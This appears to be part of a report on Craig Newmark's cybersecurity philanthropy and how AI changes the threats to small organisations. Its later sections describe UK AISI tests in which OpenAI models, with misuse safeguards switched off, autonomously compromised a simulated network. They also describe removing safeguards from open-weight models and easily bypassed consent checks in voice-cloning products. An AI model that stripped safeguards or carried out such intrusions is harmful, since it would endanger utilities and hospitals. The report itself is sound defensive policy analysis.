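A more serious problem, which IST acknowledged, is that it could not confirm that the victims lacked the safeguards. If a company had followed the Blueprint and been attacked anyway, that would be evidence against the Blueprint, but this method would count it as evidence in favour. The sample also came from one insurer's policyholders, and many small organisations can't get cyber insurance.

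By July 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) was attributing the 70 percent figure to the insurer study rather than to the original estimate. Both versions apply only if an organisation implements the safeguards correctly, which is hard for an office with no technical staff. The Blueprint is still a sensible list of safeguards, but the 70 percent figure is not a measured success rate.

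### UnDisruptable27

IST's other large Newmark-funded project, UnDisruptable27, deals with attackers who want to cause damage rather than collect a ransom. It is named after 2027, the year by which China's leadership wants to be ready for conflict. It focuses particularly on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that has broken into American utilities. In June 2025 Newmark added $3.2 million over two years to his earlier seed funding, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *$3.2 million from Craig Newmark Philanthropies accelerates IST’s UnDisruptable27 effort* (2025).

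The project concentrates on water, power and hospitals because a failure in one can cause a failure in another. Water utilities need power for their pumps, and a hospital can't treat patients for long without water. An attacker could therefore shut down a well-defended hospital by attacking the small utility that supplies it. In its pilot phase, the project identified these connections as the greatest threat to life.

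The project uses cyber-informed engineering, a method from the Idaho National Laboratory, to protect small utilities. Engineers start with the worst physical damage that an attacker could do and then change the plant so that it can't happen. For example, a mechanical limit on a pump still works when an attacker controls the software. The method suits small utilities because it doesn't depend on keeping every intruder out.

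The team planned to work with a dozen hospital communities, run regional exercises and share the lessons with about 6,000 hospitals. Eight months later it was still looking for communities to host the pilots, as Corman, Ross and Leiserson (2026) wrote in *UnDisruptable27 Newsletter*. In March 2026 it was still asking for nominations. In the meantime it had held town halls for its volunteers and spoken at conferences. Joshua Corman, who leads the project, had testified to New Hampshire's legislature and, at Dartmouth, run a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a simulated emergency.

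The Institute for Security and Technology's *UnDisruptable27* archive, which runs to April 2026, consists of events, podcasts and commentary, with no results from a pilot community. This work may raise awareness, but none of it is evidence that a water plant is safer. Engineering work at a utility is slow, so the lack of results by spring doesn't mean the approach has failed. But the project has far less time than it planned for. Corman said in June 2025 that only eighteen months were left, which puts the deadline at the end of 2026.

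### Toolkits and shared services

Newmark's support for the Global Cyber Alliance (GCA) began before Cyber Civil Defense. In April 2019, GCA announced $1.068 million from CNP for free toolkits to protect journalists, election offices and community groups before the 2020 election (Global Cyber Alliance, 2019). That December, it announced another $750,000 for user forums, translations into six languages and a toolkit for officials (Global Cyber Alliance, 2019). GCA and Mastercard had already built a toolkit for small businesses.

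A toolkit combines free security software with step-by-step instructions. Like the Blueprint, GCA's toolkits follow the Center for Internet Security's controls. Any number of people can use them at little extra cost, but someone in the office has to find the toolkit and do the work, so they are most useful to an organisation with at least one technically confident employee.

Shared internet services require less of the user. GCA helped IBM and another nonprofit create Quad9, a free service that blocks connections to known malicious websites. Once set up, Quad9, unlike Take9, protects people even if they don't notice anything wrong.

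Many nonprofits that run services like this struggle to pay for upkeep. The Common Good Cyber Fund pools donations to support them, along with groups that protect journalists, human rights defenders and other people at high risk. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, set up the fund with GCA. Its donors include CNP and the governments of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and, by June 2026, Germany. The fund's announcements don't show how much each donor gave, so Newmark's share is unclear.

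In late 2025 the Internet Society Foundation invited a small group of nonprofits to apply for pilot grants and awarded six, worth $1.9 million:

| Recipient | Grant | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now | $400,000 | A round-the-clock digital security helpline |
| Shadowserver Foundation | $400,000 | Scanning the internet and warning network owners |
| CyberPeace Institute | $300,000 | Volunteers, training and support for groups at risk |
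| Global Cyber Alliance | $300,000 | Managing the Common Good Cyber network, and general costs |
| Internet Security Research Group | $300,000 | Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections |
| Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams | $200,000 | Training for teams that respond to attacks |

GCA chairs the fund's advisory committee, and its own grant partly pays it to do so. Someone has to do this work, but the arrangement is a good reason to choose later recipients publicly. The Internet Society Foundation (2026) held an open call from 23 June to 4 August, offering at least $3.5 million through about 15 two-year grants. At $3.5 million, each recipient would get an average of less than $120,000 a year, which might pay for one engineer. The foundation does not appear to have announced the recipients by early December 2026.

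The money supports groups such as Shadowserver. Every day, Shadowserver contacts addresses across the older but still widely used IPv4 system to see which devices respond and whether they have a known weakness. It checks only selected addresses in the newer IPv6 system, which has too many to scan in full.

Shadowserver also looks for machines that criminals have already taken over. Some of its evidence comes from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break into them. Other evidence comes from sinkholes, servers that replace the ones criminals use to control infected machines. The infected machines then contact Shadowserver instead, revealing their addresses.

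Shadowserver sorts these findings by network and sends free daily reports to more than 9,000 network owners and to national response teams covering 175 countries. Each owner has to trace the address to a machine, then update it, clean it or take it offline. If the repair works, the problem should disappear from later reports.

If a rural water utility leaves a control panel open to the internet, Shadowserver may find it within a day. But Shadowserver sends its warning to the network's registered owner, which could be the utility's internet provider, and the provider then has to pass it on to someone who understands it. Shadowserver can't repair anything itself. Its grant may still be the easiest of Newmark's to evaluate, because the same scans could be used to measure how quickly exposed machines disappear from the results after their owners receive a report.

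### Public money and safer products

One objection is that volunteers and charity can't do the work of government, and federal help has been shrinking. CISA had about 3,732 funded positions in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). By May 2026 it had lost roughly a third of its workforce, as Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported.

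The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would give CISA $2.49 billion and 2,865 positions, 867 fewer than in 2026, according to the professional association AFCEA, which cites the agency's budget documents. News reports put the cut at either $707 million, the figure in the White House summary, or about $386 million, the net reduction after transfers and adjustments.

Many of those positions are empty, so the request is a little less severe than it looks. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* put the workforce at about 2,200 in June 2026 and reported that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was aiming for about 2,800. CISA could therefore hire several hundred people and still end up much smaller than it was in 2025. The administration says it is returning the agency to its original mission of protecting federal networks and critical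 infrastructure. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that the request would also reduce CISA's nationwide force of security advisers and its training for infrastructure operators, which are the federal services most similar to what clinics and volunteers provide.

Newmark can't make up the difference. Even the smaller cut, for a single year, is nearly four times the $100 million that CNP publishes for its whole cybersecurity effort. Cybersecurity clinics reached 713 organisations in their best year, while the United States has about 6,000 hospitals and more than 32 million small businesses.

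The grantees largely agree with the objection. Ogée described volunteering as a short-term solution, worried about making communities dependent on it, and said "it isn't right that we have to resort to volunteers". The Corps' 2025 roadmap, by Powazek and Menna, gives volunteers a supporting role. It calls for technology companies to make products that are secure without expert help, and for states to provide shared security services for small organisations. Powazek and Menna argue that a school should be able to use a computer safely without understanding how it works, just as people can drive safely without understanding an engine.

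The insurer's cases suggest that safer products would help. Eleven of the 38 attacks succeeded because of an unpatched flaw or a problem with multi-factor authentication. Automatic updates and multi-factor authentication turned on by default might have prevented many of these, even at organisations that hadn't read a Blueprint. Volunteers can't change how a manufacturer designs its software, but they can report which products cause their clients the most trouble.

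Public money is also slow to arrive. Menna and Powazek warned in 2025 that the lapse of two federal grant programmes could leave states, localities and tribes with less to spend. New York has made $2.5 million available to help water systems meet new security standards. A bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 would authorise $50 million a year for small and rural water utilities, about thirty times what UnDisruptable27 receives from Newmark.

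## Threats made possible by AI and the grants that address them

AI has made both halves of Newmark's cybersecurity work more difficult. Scammers can use it to make more attempts for less money, so people and organisations with little to steal become worth attacking. It also finds flaws in software faster than manufacturers can fix them, which is especially a problem for small utilities and hospitals that are slow to install the fixes.

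### Cheaper scams and smaller victims

A scam is profitable when the average attempt brings in more than it costs. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each victim loses $1,000, so that an attempt brings in $1 on average. If each attempt takes $5 of staff time, the scammer loses $4, but if software cuts the cost to 10 cents, the scammer makes 90 cents.

Cheaper attempts also let scammers profit from victims who lose less. At the same success rate, a scammer who spends $5 per attempt must take at least $5,000 from each victim to break even, while one who spends 10 cents needs only $100.

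Michael Enos of TechSoup, a charity that supplies technology to other nonprofits, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI was making phishing and impersonation cheaper, so attackers could earn more by going after smaller and more vulnerable targets. Charities are attractive targets because they hold information about wealthy donors. In December 2023 Newmark gave TechSoup $250,000 for a programme that helps charities improve their security, a grant that addresses the problem without mentioning AI.

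AI makes less difference to the crudest scams, since bulk email already cost almost nothing to send. The expensive part of a scam was human labour, such as researching a victim or keeping up a conversation for weeks. AI can do much of this work, so scammers can afford to target ordinary people with methods that once made sense only against the rich.

Scammers' low costs also limit what public education can do. In the UC San Diego trial, training reduced the odds of a click by about a tenth. If public education reduced successful scams by the same proportion, the average takings in the example would fall from $1 to about 90 cents. A scammer with costs of 95 cents would have to stop, but one with costs of 10 cents would carry on and could recover the lost income by sending about a tenth more messages.

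### Flaws found faster than vendors can fix them

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected software makers access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported, based on a recording of a Microsoft meeting in May, that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April alone it had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

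Microsoft planned to fix SharePoint's critical bugs first, turn to the important ones in August and then start on about 300 moderate ones, according to the investigation republished in Techdirt's *Cybersecurity stories*. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and a former National Security Agency official, objected that leaving minor flaws until last is risky because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that its risk assessments had long accounted for this. It would not disclose how many bugs it had fixed since the meeting.

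Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, without human help, had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a way into that network. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

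*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than a skilled human attacker would charge for two days' work.

The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions, and its software updates dated from before September 2026. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

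A large company with a round-the-clock security team could therefore expect to do better than the simulated one, but a rural hospital might not, because such hospitals normally run old software and have nobody monitoring for attacks. Their main protection is that criminals ordinarily can't use the leading models without safeguards.

That protection may not last long, because people can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. It later measured a narrower gap, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the leading models' most recent jumps. If they follow at roughly the old pace, attackers could have abilities similar to Astra's, without safeguards, during 2027.

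### Why slow patchers are the most exposed

A flaw remains dangerous after the manufacturer publishes a fix, because attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong and then look for systems that don't have it yet. AI speeds up this work, which leaves operators less time to install the fix before an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that fixes come out steadily through the year and that attackers need 60 days to turn each one into a working attack. An organisation that installs updates every 90 days is open to attack for an average of 5 days per flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the average rises to 40 days. For an organisation that installs updates every week, the average rises from zero to about seven hours.

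Small utilities are understandably slow to update. They lack staff, and a water plant can't stop its pumps whenever a manufacturer publishes an update. Some equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer issues fixes.

The number of fixes is growing too. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

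Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The evidence so far suggests that attackers are using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. There is less evidence that they have begun to exploit the many newly discovered ones.

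### Which Newmark grants name AI

At least two of Newmark's publicised grants mention AI. In September 2024 he promised $2 million to Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group, for its ratings and reviews of AI products, a cybersecurity campaign for parents and teachers, and advocacy for laws on data privacy and social media (Common Sense Media, 2024). According to the announcement, earlier CNP money helped develop the ratings system. The announcement doesn't break down the $2 million by project or explain how products are rated.

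The Chronicle put Newmark's gifts to Common Sense Media at $14 million over a decade, for work on "cybersecurity and AI safety". Much of the money probably paid for work unrelated to AI, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. "AI safety" here refers to work such as product ratings, which can help a parent decide whether a child should use a chatbot but don't make it harder for a criminal to use AI against a bank customer or a water plant.

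The other grant is the $5 million for Consumer Reports, which covers investigations of AI systems. In March 2025, Consumer Reports published an assessment of voice-cloning products, which imitate a person's voice from a recording. Scammers have used such voices to pose as relatives in trouble. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, said in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the trick was old but its pace and the believability of the voices had changed.

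The researchers used products from six companies to try to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript made them record a consent statement, although Consumer Reports found this easy to get around. Resemble AI also had somewhat better safeguards.

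The design suits the question, because a scammer is likely to start with audio already posted online. Requiring users to tick a box does not stop people who are willing to lie. But the assessment covered only six products and measured how easily people could misuse them, not how often they did.

One company pointed to its existing safeguards, including a block on cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. The block might prevent a fake speech by a politician, but it doesn't protect a grandmother from a scammer who clones her grandson's voice.

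Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommended a technical check that the speaker has agreed to the cloning, along with stronger enforcement of existing consumer protection laws. Like Quad9, such a check would protect people who never notice anything wrong.

It is unclear whether Newmark paid for the assessment, because the summary does not list a funder. The $5 million grant probably came a few months earlier and covers a relevant subject, but Consumer Reports did not mention voice cloning when it announced the grant.

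Craig Newmark Philanthropies (CNP) does not appear to have announced any grant for technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, or for tests like AISI's of dangerous AI abilities. CNP lists its causes as military families and veterans, Cyber Civil Defense, "promoting the truth" and pigeon rescue. Newmark may still have funded such work, since some of his money moves through channels that are hard to trace. A general grant to an organisation that also studies AI does not show that he paid for the AI research.

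### Basic precautions and the calls for AI-powered defence

Most of Newmark's grantees promote precautions that predate current AI models, such as installing updates and using multi-factor authentication. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for more ambitious measures in an open letter, warning that "status quo security won't be enough" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They argued that defenders had a short time to use AI to find and fix old flaws before AI-enabled attacks became more widespread. They wanted security companies to make AI-powered defence available to infrastructure operators, and called for money and hands-on help for operators with small budgets.

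Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they would profit from such a surge. But the weaknesses they listed include unpatched software, weak authentication and excessive permissions, all of which the ransomware Blueprint already tells small organisations to fix.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, similarly said AI had "dragged to the surface" decades-old problems, and he blamed the neglect of basic security (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Later that month he said the government was working with industry to deploy AI models across infrastructure sectors as quickly as possible (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He also wanted incentives to replace ageing, unsupported equipment.

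The precautions Newmark's grantees teach are therefore still the right ones, but carrying them out by hand may be too slow. A student volunteer can help a clinic write a good update policy, but the clinic will still be exposed if nobody installs the updates for three months. UnDisruptable27's physical safeguards have an advantage because they don't depend on prompt updates.

AI-powered defence has a similar weakness, since someone has to act on what it finds, and even Microsoft's engineers fell behind. A utility with no engineers would gain little from a list of 200 flaws, and letting software fix them unsupervised could interrupt the water supply. Attackers don't have to worry about breaking things. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, likewise warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

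In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to AI cyberdefence for frontline defenders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*. That is ten times CNP's published total for cybersecurity.

A month later, *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation* (Neuberger, 2026) announced a nonprofit that will give public institutions AI and security tools, training and hands-on support. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, wants it to help many of the same kinds of organisations that Newmark's clinics and volunteers help, including small cities, school districts and rural hospitals. The clinics already know hundreds of such organisations and could introduce them to the foundation, and clinic students could help install the tools and explain the results.
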